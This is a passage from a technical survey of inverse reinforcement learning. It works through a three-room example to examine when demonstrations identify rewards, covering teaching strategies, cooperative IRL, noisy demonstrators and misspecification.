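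They expect such guarantees to be hard to obtain for an expert who is simply optimal, as the three rooms illustrate. Suppose the learner's rewards are (1, 0, 0.999), which fit the demonstrations. In the new building, door A leads to room B one time in a hundred. The learner now values door A at 8.91 and door C at about 8.99, so it goes to C and loses 8.955, almost the entire available return. The learner with the shaped reward on states and actions can tolerate a much larger change. If doors A and C each lead to the other's room with probability p, it keeps taking door A, which is the right choice until p exceeds one half.

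If a learned reward makes the teacher's action strictly best in every state, a small enough change in the dynamics won't alter the learner's choices or the correct ones. How small the change must be depends on how much better the best action is than the next best, under both the learned reward and the true one. Optimal demonstrations don't set a minimum above zero for this gap under the learned reward, so no amount of change is safe for every reward that fits them.

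### More feedback in the same environment

A teacher that compared trajectories as well as demonstrating could settle the order of the original three rooms by saying that it prefers B to C. But some environments don't contain the trajectories needed for this comparison.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that, when rewards are linear in features, a wrong reward can fit all possible feedback from one environment but conflict with feedback from another. In each environment, the differences in feature counts between pairs of possible trajectories span a space. Such a wrong reward exists if the second environment adds a direction outside the first environment's space.

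The proof constructs the wrong reward by adding a multiple of a direction u to the true weights. Because u is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment, this changes no comparison there. But u is not perpendicular to every difference in the second environment, so a large enough multiple reverses a comparison there.

Suppose the teaching takes place in a building where room C has no door, so every comparison is between A and B. A beats B by 0.5 under both the true weights (1, 0.5, 0) and the alternative weights (0.5, 0, 1), so these comparisons can't distinguish them. When C gets a door, a learner with the alternative weights goes through it and loses 9.

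The learner in the locked-door example failed because optimal demonstrations give no information about how B compares with C, even though the environment would have allowed that comparison. This theorem does not explain the failure, because the original environment already contains trajectories to all three rooms and locking a door adds no new direction.

The same paper compares two small grids that have the same true reward and the same two cell colours, white and grey. The cells are arranged differently in each grid, and the terminal state, where the task ends, is in a different place. Every reward that fits all the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fits those in the second, but not the other way round. So a learner taught in the first grid can act well in both, while one taught only in the second may fail in the first. The paper attributes this difference to the spans. But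 with only two colours, almost any layout that contains both already spans every direction, so a more likely explanation is that acting optimally requires finer choices in the first grid.

The three rooms have a similar asymmetry. Leaving aside ties, a learner taught the full policy in the building with the corridor from B to C would go to B in the original building if door A is locked. A learner taught in the original building might take the corridor when moved to the other one.

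To check that their two grids were not a special case, the researchers computed the feasible rewards for 200 random two-by-three grids. Some grids left only a thin wedge of possible rewards. Others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger one, even though every calculation used all the optimal demonstrations.

### Lucas's critique

Economists met this problem when they tried to predict the effects of government policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that econometric models consist of people's optimal decision rules, and that these rules change when people's circumstances do. A new tax or regulation therefore changes the relationships that the economist estimated from past data. In the terms used here, the econometric model is a copied policy, and the new tax or regulation is a change in the environment.

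Cao and colleagues use Lucas's critique to explain why finding some reward that fits observed behaviour is not enough. To predict what people will do in a changed environment, an economist may need the specific reward they face.

The critique is therefore a reason to infer preferences, but preferences that explain past behavior may still predict the wrong response to a new policy. An economist who has only seen people take door A could replace the rule "people take door A" with the preferences (1, 0, 0.5) for doors A, B and C. If the government then closes door A, this model predicts that everyone will move to C, when they will actually move to B. Similarly, forecasting how Danish car owners would respond to a different tax requires more than preferences that explain their past purchases. Either the data must rule out preferences that imply a different response, or the economist must justify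 ruling them out by assumption.

### When the environment will not change

A learner that will only work in one environment does not need to know the full reward. In the original building, knowing the order of B and C would not increase the learner's return, so a teacher would waste effort by trying to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

Restricting the reward to help it work in other environments can make the learner worse in the current one. Fu and colleagues also tested their method on four standard simulated tasks without changing the environment. With rewards that depended on both states and actions, it did about as well as a method that only imitates the expert. But when the task was teaching a simulated "half-cheetah" to run, restricting the reward to states lowered the score from 1,839.8 to 891.9, although the same restriction had helped with the disabled ant.

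The teacher also doesn't need the environment to stay exactly the same. If a change only removes actions that the optimal policy never takes, that policy keeps its value, and the remaining policies were already no better. This holds under both the teacher's reward and the learner's, so a learner for which the teacher's action was strictly best in every state still loses nothing. In the three rooms, bricking up door B, door C, or both would not harm any such learner. The guarantee no longer holds if door A is locked, or if a door is added to a room that the learner has never had to value.

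## When the optimal policy is not the best demonstration

So far the teacher has always demonstrated its own optimal policy, choosing only where each demonstration starts. Even interactive teachers usually work this way. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teacher that watches the learner's current policy and picks the next demonstration to correct it, but every demonstration is still a run of the optimal policy. A teacher can sometimes do better by showing something else, either because the learner can't see or do everything the teacher can, or because the learner knows that someone is teaching it.

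### A learner that sees only some of the features

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study a learner whose features differ from the teacher's. For example, a human driver reacts to high-level features of the traffic, while a self-driving car has only cameras and distance sensors. If φ(s) is the true list of features in state s, the learner receives Aφ(s). They call the matrix A the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features. The learner looks for a policy whose feature counts, as seen through A, match the teacher's.

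Their example is a corridor of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Suppose the learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The mirror-image policy goes left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2. It visits the middle cell exactly as often as the optimal policy, so the learner may adopt it instead.

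The teacher could instead go to the middle cell and alternate between cells 3 and 4. This policy also has a mirror image, but a less harmful one. With a discount factor of 0.9, and the rewards as listed, the returns are:

| Demonstration | Return if the learner copies it | Return if the learner adopts its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between cells 4 and 5 (optimal) | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 2.09 | −2.09 |

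The suboptimal demonstration improves only the worst case. A learner that chooses between the two matching policies with equal probability averages zero after either demonstration. No demonstration can guarantee a return above zero, because every policy in this corridor has a mirror image that looks the same to the learner and has the opposite return. The problem also depends on the learner matching feature counts. If the learner knew which cell it was in and could see the teacher step left or right, it could copy the steps.

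Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk. This is narrower than the general teaching risk of machine teaching. They scale the true weights w* to length 1 and define

ρ = the largest value of w*·v over all vectors v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

The learner cannot observe the directions v with Av = 0, so ρ is the length of the part of w* that lies in those directions. ρ is 0 if the learner observes everything the reward depends on and 1 if the learner observes none of it.

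In the corridor, the squares of the five weights are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 2.5. A learner that sees only the middle cell misses the full 2.5, so ρ = 1. If it also sees the right end cell, the squares it misses add up to 1.5, and ρ = √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.775. If it sees the middle cell and both end cells, ρ = √(0.5/2.5) ≈ 0.447.

Their Theorem 1 turns this into a bound on performance. Suppose the learner's feature counts, as the learner sees them, are within ε of the teacher's. Then the true returns of the two policies differ by less than

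ε/σ + ρ × D

Here D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a vector perpendicular to every hidden direction, and it equals 1 if A only deletes features.

We can prove this by splitting the difference between the two policies' feature counts into a hidden part, which the learner can't see, and a visible part at right angles to it. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ, and since w* has length 1, it changes the return by less than ε/σ. The hidden part is no longer than D, and each unit of its length changes the return by at most ρ.

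### Teaching features

If demonstrations alone give no useful guarantee, the teacher can show the learner a new feature. This could mean pointing out an overlooked quantity to a person or installing a sensor on a robot. A teacher free to choose any feature would choose the reward itself, w*·φ(s), which brings ρ to zero at once. Haug and colleagues rule this out by allowing only features from a fixed list. Their greedy algorithm adds the feature that lowers ρ most, lets the learner train again on the teacher's demonstrations, and repeats.

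The corridor shows how conservative ρ is. Only the optimal policy visits cell 5 as often as possible, so a learner that can see cell 5 and exactly matches the teacher's number of visits to it must follow the optimal policy. Its loss is zero even though ρ is still 0.775, and the second end cell adds nothing.

This example also contradicts their Proposition 1, according to which, if ρ is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. Once the learner can see cell 5, a reward for being in cell 5 makes the policy optimal. The proof assumes that the possible feature counts form a region with a smooth boundary. In a finite environment, the region has flat sides and corners, and the same corner can be best for many different rewards.

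A more practical problem is that ρ changes when we add a constant to the rewards. In the three rooms, subtracting 1 from the reward in every room lowers the return of every policy by 9 and leaves their ranking alone. Suppose the learner can see only one of the three rooms and matches the teacher's visits to it:

| Room the learner sees | ρ with rewards (1, 0.5, 0) | ρ with rewards (0, −0.5, −1) | Largest possible loss |
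|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.447 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.894 | 0.894 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0.447 | 4.5 |

With the original rewards, the greedy teacher would first teach the learner to recognise room A, which is the right choice. With the shifted rewards, it would start with room C, and the learner might then go to B.

The method still did well in experiments. Haug and colleagues used random 20-by-20 grids, with one feature for each block of four cells and 70 random features that the teacher could add. Over 100 trials, the greedy teacher did much better than one that added features at random. A teacher that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature did slightly better still, but it took far longer and needed to know the learner's algorithm. In a separate test, the learner's results varied less when ρ was small. Learners with a large ρ often did well too, especially when the discount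 factor was high, because a learner that can find just one distant source of reward then still has time to collect from it.

### A learner that cannot do what the teacher does

A learner may see every feature and still be unable to follow the demonstration. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that teaches a vegetarian to cook by demonstrating how to roast a chicken. In the paper's grid world, collecting a star gives a reward of 1 and collecting a plus gives 0.9. Both reappear immediately, so the optimal policy is to find the nearest star and stay there. But this learner refuses to spend much time near green cells. Shown the optimal policy, it adopts the permitted policy with the closest feature counts, which earns less reward than another policy it could have followed.

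Suppose the learner in the three-room example cannot use door A, but the teacher shows it anyway, with feature counts of (9, 0, 0). Among the policies open to the learner, the closest in Euclidean distance is a coin toss between B and C, with counts of (0, 4.5, 4.5) and a return of 2.25. If the teacher shows door B instead, the learner can match it exactly and get a return of 4.5.

A teacher who knows the constraints can find the best policy that satisfies them and demonstrate that instead. This never does worse than demonstrating the optimal policy, because the policy the learner would adopt after an optimal demonstration is also one of the candidates. Tschiatschek and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher who neither knows the constraints nor gets any feedback generally can't improve on ignoring them.

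### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that a teacher demonstrates what they would have done anyway. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models teaching as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward. The rules don't require teaching, but a robot that understands the reward better will earn more of it, so the human may earn more overall by giving up some reward to inform the robot.

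"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two phases. The human demonstrates in the learning phase, and the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. The robot can't learn anything more about the reward during deployment, so its best policy is the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. The human demonstrates by making two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Before the demonstration, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

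An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, and the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 in their own production to gain 4.1 from the robot's. One of each is the better demonstration whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

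An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove only that there are games where this happens, but the example requires little more than a robot whose choices matter much more than the human's.

They also tested the idea in a grid where the reward depends on the distance to several landmarks. The demonstrator starts in the middle, and the robot later starts in a random place. An expert demonstrator heads for the point with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where that point is and little else. For their instructive demonstrator, they first compute the feature counts that the robot would expect to see under the true reward. The demonstrator then chooses the trajectory with the highest value of

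reward of the trajectory − η × (distance from the expected feature counts)²

where η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to inform the robot. In one grid with two areas of high reward, the resulting path visits both.

In tests on 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less return when it learned from the instructive demonstrations, and the reward it inferred was closer to the true one. The demonstrator was a program that knew how the robot would learn, so the tests show what a skilled teacher could achieve, not how people actually teach.

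The result also depends on how close to optimal the robot expects the demonstrator to be. The robot lost least when it expected moderately noisy behaviour. It learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, the teacher cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same trajectory. In the three rooms, a teacher could try to show that B is second best by taking door A on most walks and door B on a few. A learner that expects perfection would conclude that A and B have equal rewards, while one that allows for mistakes could correctly rank A above B.

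Computing the best pair of strategies for the game assumes that the human and the robot can agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the two learn over repeated rounds without a central planner. People may still find their strategy hard to carry out. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that performing a task well could be easier than teaching it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

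### How people show a task

People change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares doing a task with showing someone how to do it. Its starting point is that the numbers 2, 2, 2 and the numbers 2, 18, 202 are both samples of even numbers, but only the second set would help someone who didn't already know the concept.

Their model has three layers. A person doing the task usually picks the actions with the highest Q-values but sometimes makes mistakes. An observer who knows this uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward function is after seeing a trajectory. A person showing the task then picks trajectories that lead the observer to the right reward R:

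P(show trajectory j, given R) ∝ P(observer infers R, given j)^α

At α = 0, the teacher picks trajectories at random, and as α grows, it picks the most informative one more and more reliably.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one if a partner who watched their moves could then find it. For two of the goals, the model predicts that people showing the goal to a partner will prefer a route that heads away from the other goals early on. Those showing the goal chose such routes on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

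The second experiment is closer to teaching a reward function. Ho and colleagues gave 58 people a grid with white, orange, purple and cyan tiles. White tiles were always safe, while each of the other colours could be safe or lose the player two points. People doing the task walked efficiently to the goal. Those showing it made detours over safe coloured tiles and went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. A standard IRL algorithm, which did not account for teaching, recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing group's behaviour than from the doing group's.

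This doesn't show that people will give up reward to teach, because the detours carried no penalty and the two groups earned about the same number of points. In effect, the people who were showing chose the most informative of several equally good paths. When a demonstrator crosses an orange tile that they could have avoided without losing points, an observer learns that orange is as safe as white. A tie gives the same information, and a demonstrator who always takes the shortest path may never provide it.

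### Looking for rewards that make the lesson informative

A learner that knows it is being taught can also draw conclusions from what the teacher chose not to show. Brown and Niekum built this into an algorithm called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). Standard Bayesian IRL scores each candidate reward function by how probable it makes the demonstrated actions. Brown and Niekum multiply that score by

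exp(−λ × information gap)

For each candidate reward, the algorithm computes the optimal policy and the inequalities that define its feasible set. It then runs SCOT to find the demonstrations that a good teacher of that policy would have given, and keeps as many of them as the learner received. It scores this set and the learner's set by how closely their inequalities match the full list, using the angles between the boundaries. The information gap is the difference between the two scores. The algorithm favors a candidate if the learner's demonstrations look both optimal and informative under it. The parameter λ represents how sure the learner is that the teacher chose the demonstrations carefully, and λ = 0 gives standard Bayesian IRL.

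Brown and Niekum's small example is a row of orange, white and black states. After one short demonstration, several policies are still possible, and standard Bayesian IRL assigns them equal probability. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and better than white. If the teacher had preferred black to both other colours, the most informative demonstration would have run from the far left to the far right. The teacher didn't give that demonstration, so BIO-IRL assigns that preference a lower probability.

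They also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, with 50 random reward functions. It needed fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL to learn a good policy. But SCOT chose those demonstrations, so the teacher was exactly the kind that BIO-IRL assumes.

BIO-IRL gets more information from the same trajectories, but the information gap depends on the candidate reward only through its optimal policy. In the three rooms, the gap is therefore always the same for the rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9). The method helps a learner find the teacher's full policy sooner, but it can't narrow down the reward any further than that policy does.

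### When the learner misjudges the teacher

The narrower inference is a mistake if the teacher wasn't choosing what to show. In Brown and Niekum's row of states, a demonstrator might start in the middle only because they were already standing there.

In a variant of the three rooms, the learner knows that room A gives a reward of 1 per step and room C gives 0.2, but not whether room B gives 0 or 1, which are equally likely. If B gives 1, a teacher who is just doing the task uses doors A and B equally often, while a teacher who is showing the reward always uses door B, because this proves that B gives 1. If B gives 0, both teachers use door A.

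Suppose the teacher takes door A. A learner that expects doing puts the probability that B pays nothing at two thirds, while a learner that expects showing is certain of it. Then someone locks door A. The learner that expects doing goes to B, which it thinks pays 1/3 on average, and the learner that expects showing goes to C. Had the teacher taken door B, both would go to B. Averaged over the two possible rewards in B, the learner's returns are:

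| | Teacher is showing | Teacher is just doing |
|---|---|---|
| Learner expects showing | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Learner expects doing | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A learner that assumes the teacher is showing gains 0.9 if it is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. A learner that assumes the teacher is just doing the task gets 4.5 either way.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the ranking in this table holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. They call people who are just doing the task literal and people who are showing it pedagogic, and use the same words for robots that expect each kind. The proof takes three steps:

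1. With a pedagogic human, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its policy is the best response to that human.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal one, because pedagogic behaviour is by definition an improvement for that robot.
3. With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its policy is the best response to that human.

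So the worst combination is a pedagogic robot with a literal human. If a robot might be wrong about the human, it is safer to assume the human is literal. The theorem doesn't show that this assumption is better when the human is known to be teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. The literal robot did better with people who were just doing the task, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had no advantage with the teaching group partly because the pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations where 30% of the teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop alone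 would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

A more accurate model of people may not fix this. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring why. In their example, one model is better than another at predicting a set of nine observations, but it gives the correct hidden causes a joint probability of 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the other. (The paper gives the second figure as 8/81, which would reverse the result, but that counts one observation too many.) When they gave the pedagogic robot a model that predicted the teachers much better, the robot's accuracy didn't improve.

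*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) is more favourable to robots that treat human actions as deliberate signals. It finds that these robots respond more to a person's actions, even when their model of the person is inaccurate, which gives the person more control over the outcome. The two findings may be compatible. Reacting strongly to each action is useful when the person can correct the robot with the next one, but the robots in Milli and Dragan's test had to guess the reward from a finished demonstration.

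Teachers can also be wrong about what a learner knows. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), the teacher picks pairs of trajectories and indicates which is better. In simulation, a teacher who knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they lost part of this advantage by teaching things the learner already knew.

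Mirenzi and Admoni's remedy is for the learner to tell the teacher something it has learned, chosen to correct the teacher's view of the learner. In a study with 101 people, this brought the learner's final reward closer to the true one than saying nothing or summarising its average belief did. When the researchers counted only the improvement that came from the participants' own teaching, the targeted statements still did better than saying nothing but no better than the summary.

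## What graded choices, imperfect teachers and comparisons reveal

A teacher who always takes the best door behaves the same way whether the next best door is worth 4.5 or 8.9. A teacher who sometimes takes a worse door can reveal more if the mistakes follow a known rule. If the teacher makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, the learner can work out the size of that loss from how often the mistake occurs.

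### From choice frequencies to rewards

The usual way to get such a rule is to give the demonstrator a bonus for randomness. In each state it earns λ times the entropy of its choice, which is zero if it always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The number λ is the temperature. The demonstrator then picks the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ π(a|s) × [Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)], summed over the actions a

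where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state), and V now includes the bonuses still to come. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the quantity in square brackets must be the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, that common quantity is V(s) itself. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The demonstrator takes each action with nonzero probability. A high temperature λ makes its choices more even, and as λ approaches zero, it approaches an ordinary optimal demonstrator.

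Taking logarithms and writing out Q turns this into a formula for the reward:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

The learner can observe π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be any function that assigns a number to each state. For each such function v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. Substituting v for V in the formula gives that reward function.

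The derivation already shows that no other reward works. We can check that this one does by substituting it into the equation for the value, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). With V = v, the sum is exp(v(s)/λ) times the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so v solves the equation. No other function solves it. For any solution V, the equation implies that the largest value of V − v is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive, since γ < 1. By the same argument, the smallest value of V − v can't be negative.

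For an optimal teacher, the formula for the feasible rewards had a free slack for every action not taken. Here −λ log π(a|s) replaces the slack, and the learner can observe it. With k actions, the policy gives k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, so one number per state remains free. That number is the state's value v, and changing it amounts to potential shaping.

In the three rooms, suppose the teacher's temperature is 4.5. The doors are worth 9, 4.5 and 0, so the probabilities are proportional to exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0), which makes them about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The learner can work backwards:

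4.5 × log(0.665/0.245) ≈ 4.5 and 4.5 × log(0.665/0.090) ≈ 9

Each unit of reward per step in a room adds 9 to the value of its door. If the rewards belong to the rooms, the reward per step in A is therefore 0.5 higher than in B and 1 higher than in C. The learner can't distinguish (1, 0.5, 0) from (11, 10.5, 10), because adding the same constant to all three rewards doesn't change the probability of any choice. But it does learn that B is better than C, which no optimal demonstration could show, so it will go to B if someone locks door A.

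A learner that doesn't know the temperature can still infer that the reward gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. If it wrongly assumes a temperature of 9, it infers rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and makes the same choices.

All this depends on attaching the rewards only to the rooms. If the doors can carry rewards too, there are six rewards to find and only two independent probabilities to find them from, which leaves four values free. Setting all four to zero gives rewards of −1.83, −6.33 and −10.83 at the doors and zero inside the rooms. These rewards fit the teacher's behaviour perfectly but contain no information beyond it. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that entropy-regularised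 IRL is the same problem as behaviour cloning if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies, multiplied by the temperature.

The data can sometimes refute the assumption that rewards belong to states. Suppose a fourth door leads to room A or room C with equal probability. If only the rooms carry rewards, the value of this door lies halfway between those of doors A and C, so the teacher must choose it with a probability equal to the geometric mean of theirs. If the teacher chooses it more often, no reward on states can explain the behaviour. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit that keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

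A deadline can also help, even in a single environment. Suppose the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the reward doesn't depend on the time, and the learner knows the reward for the final state. On the last step, the teacher's choices depend only on the immediate reward and that known final reward. Earlier choices also depend on what comes later, so comparing them with the last ones separates the immediate reward from future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward up to a constant, if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and its choice of actions can sufficiently change how long it spends in each. In their example, where state 1 leads to state 2 or 3, state 2 leads back to 1, and state 3 leads to 2, seven steps are enough. The three rooms don't meet these conditions however long the task lasts, because the agent never returns to the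 start, so the learner can add any constant to the rewards there.

### How much noise is useful

Lowering the temperature improves performance, but serious mistakes soon become too rare to count. The table shows the three rooms at three temperatures. Its last column gives roughly how many walks the learner must watch to estimate the difference in reward between A and C with a standard error of 0.05.

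| Temperature | Walks through A, B, C | Teacher's average return | Walks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99%, 0.01%, almost never | 9.00 | 81 million |
| 4.5 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 7.09 | 1,260 |
| 45 | 36.7%, 33.2%, 30.1% | 4.80 | 60,500 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher takes door C about once in 66 million walks. Unlimited data would reveal the gap, so it is identifiable in principle, but collecting enough walks is impractical. At a temperature of 45, the teacher uses all three doors often, and the learner needs many walks to detect the small differences between their frequencies. At a temperature of 4.5, the teacher loses about a fifth of the return and is by far the most informative of the three.

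The error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of walks, so halving it takes four times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same rate holds widely for rewards that are linear in features, with the squared error falling in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When the model is correct and the environment is deterministic, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their error measure gives more weight to the reward directions that affect behaviour more.

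They also extend the identifiability results from finite tables to general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones such as positions and speeds. For linear rewards, changing the weights in some directions may have no effect on the demonstrator's behaviour, and those directions are the same whatever the true weights are. In the three rooms, with one feature per room, the only such direction raises all three rewards equally.

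### Demonstrators with a limit on their losses

A learner may not know any rule that describes the demonstrators' mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues instead give the learner a limit ε for each demonstrator, which is the most its return can fall short of the best policy's. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

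In the three rooms, an optimal teacher shows that w_A ≥ w_B. Suppose a second demonstrator takes door B and declares a loss of at most 4.5. Then 9w_A − 9w_B ≤ 4.5, so B's reward is at most 0.5 lower than A's. If A's reward is 1 and no room has a negative reward, the range of possible rewards for B narrows from 0–1 to 0.5–1.

Adding a demonstrator while keeping the earlier ones never enlarges the feasible set. It strictly shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time on states and actions that no earlier one has shown, and if its declared limit is small enough relative to that time.

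Kim and colleagues mainly study what happens without an optimal demonstrator. They prove two bounds on how much the true optimal policy could appear to lose under a reward that satisfies the constraints. For any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, the first bound adds the distance between the mixture's behaviour and optimal behaviour to the average of the declared limits. Demonstrators who are each good at a different part of the task can therefore give a small bound together. The second bound needs no demonstrator close to optimal, but it requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is near its limit under a correct reward and would exceed that limit under the wrong one.

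They also construct data on which the error of two common approaches stays fixed while the first of these bounds shrinks towards zero. Maximum-entropy methods tend to assign a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't good. Methods that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators can also fail, and they have no ranking to learn from when the demonstrators are equally good at different things.

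However, these theorems do not bound policy loss. If the demonstrator at door B has a limit of 4.5 and another at door C has a limit of 9, the rewards (0.5, 0.5, 0.51) satisfy both constraints. The true optimal policy loses only 0.09 under those rewards, but a learner that acts on them walks through door C and loses 9 under the true rewards. Rewards that are nearly the same everywhere will satisfy any limits above zero, even if the wrong room has a slightly higher reward. Kim and colleagues recognise that constant rewards always remain feasible, and they treat the choice among feasible rewards as a separate problem.

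The limits also have to be correct. If the demonstrator at door B falsely claims to lose at most 1, the learner concludes that B's reward is at least 0.89 when A's is 1, and rules out the true reward.

### When nobody knows how rational the teacher is

Every inference so far has relied on an assumption about how the teacher turns rewards into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider what a learner can infer without one. They define a planner as a rule p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

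Any reward fits the teacher's behaviour, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. A less contrived planner favours low rewards over high ones. In the three rooms, a teacher with rewards (1, 0.5, 0) who favours high values behaves exactly like one with rewards (−1, −0.5, 0) who favours low values at the same temperature. A robot that accepts the second explanation and tries to maximise the teacher's reward goes to room C and loses all 9.

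Observing more environments won't resolve this ambiguity, because an agent that minimises −R behaves the same as one that maximises R in every building, whichever doors are locked or swapped. This is worse than the ambiguity between B and C, where locking a single door can reveal the difference.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a policy doesn't reliably identify the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy alone. Some useless explanations are hardly longer than that, such as a planner that always returns the policy, paired with a reward of zero, or a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. Negating both the planner and the reward turns a sensible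 explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is long. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to state the size of every such bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The formal results also depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. But designing it would require knowing the right answer, so I don't think this makes the simplicity rule work.

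The objection is weaker when the person is teaching the learner than when the learner is just observing a stranger. A teacher can say, "I usually take the better door," and the learner can adopt that as an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can work, and call them normative because no amount of observation could supply them. But they doubt that people can simply report their own planner. People overlook their own biases, and their accounts of what they value change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

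### When the assumption is wrong

A learner with a definite model of the teacher can still have the wrong one. The mistake is harmless if the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. By that standard, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the assumption of an optimal teacher is not robust to any misspecification. For example, if the learner assumes that the teacher takes only optimal actions and sees the teacher with a temperature of 4.5 use all three doors, it concludes that the doors are equally good. It then picks one at random and loses 4.5 on average.

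The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q is the optimal Q-value without any bonus for later randomness. Under this model the most frequent action is always the best one, so the learner will get the optimal policy right for any teacher whose most frequent action is the best, whatever the pattern of the other mistakes. For example, if a teacher takes door A 80% of the time and doors B and C 10% each, the learner wrongly infers that B and C are equally good. This makes no difference until someone locks door A. The learner then chooses between B and C at random and loses 2.25 on average.

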